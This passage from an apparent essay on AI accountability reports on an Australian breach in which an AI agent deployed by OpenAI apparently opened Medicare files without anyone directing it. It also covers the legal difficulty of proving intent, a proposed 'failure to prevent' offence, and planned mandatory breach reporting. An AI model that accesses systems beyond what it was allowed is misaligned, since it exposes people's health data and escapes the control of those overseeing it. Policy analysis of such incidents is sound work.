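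The breach was harder to deal with under criminal law than it was for the politicians. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in the same article as Walsh, explained that a prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed the agent, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what it did. This legal problem resembles Matthias's gap, but it may not be why OpenAI has not been prosecuted so far. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

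The government's response in November was meant to close such a gap. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies, and a suggested offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Nobody would have to prove that the agent or anyone else intended anything. This test is close to the path model's questions about obligation and capacity, and to the reply about the dog in the playground.

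The claim that blame leads to weaker oversight also fails in this case, at least so far, because a breach that the government called minor led to plans for stricter oversight. But this is a single case in which the company was famous, the victim was a national government, and no ordinary user was caught between them. Perhaps nobody would have summoned Kwon if the same agent had opened a small clinic's files.

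The OpenAI breach shows most clearly that people cannot blame anyone for a breach they have not heard of, whatever standard they apply. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival AI company, both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone. Albanese said that reporting would become mandatory under legislation planned for 2027. The recommendation, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes, says only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. HeadTopics adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, much as pilots can, but that the government has not yet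 said how many days they will have.
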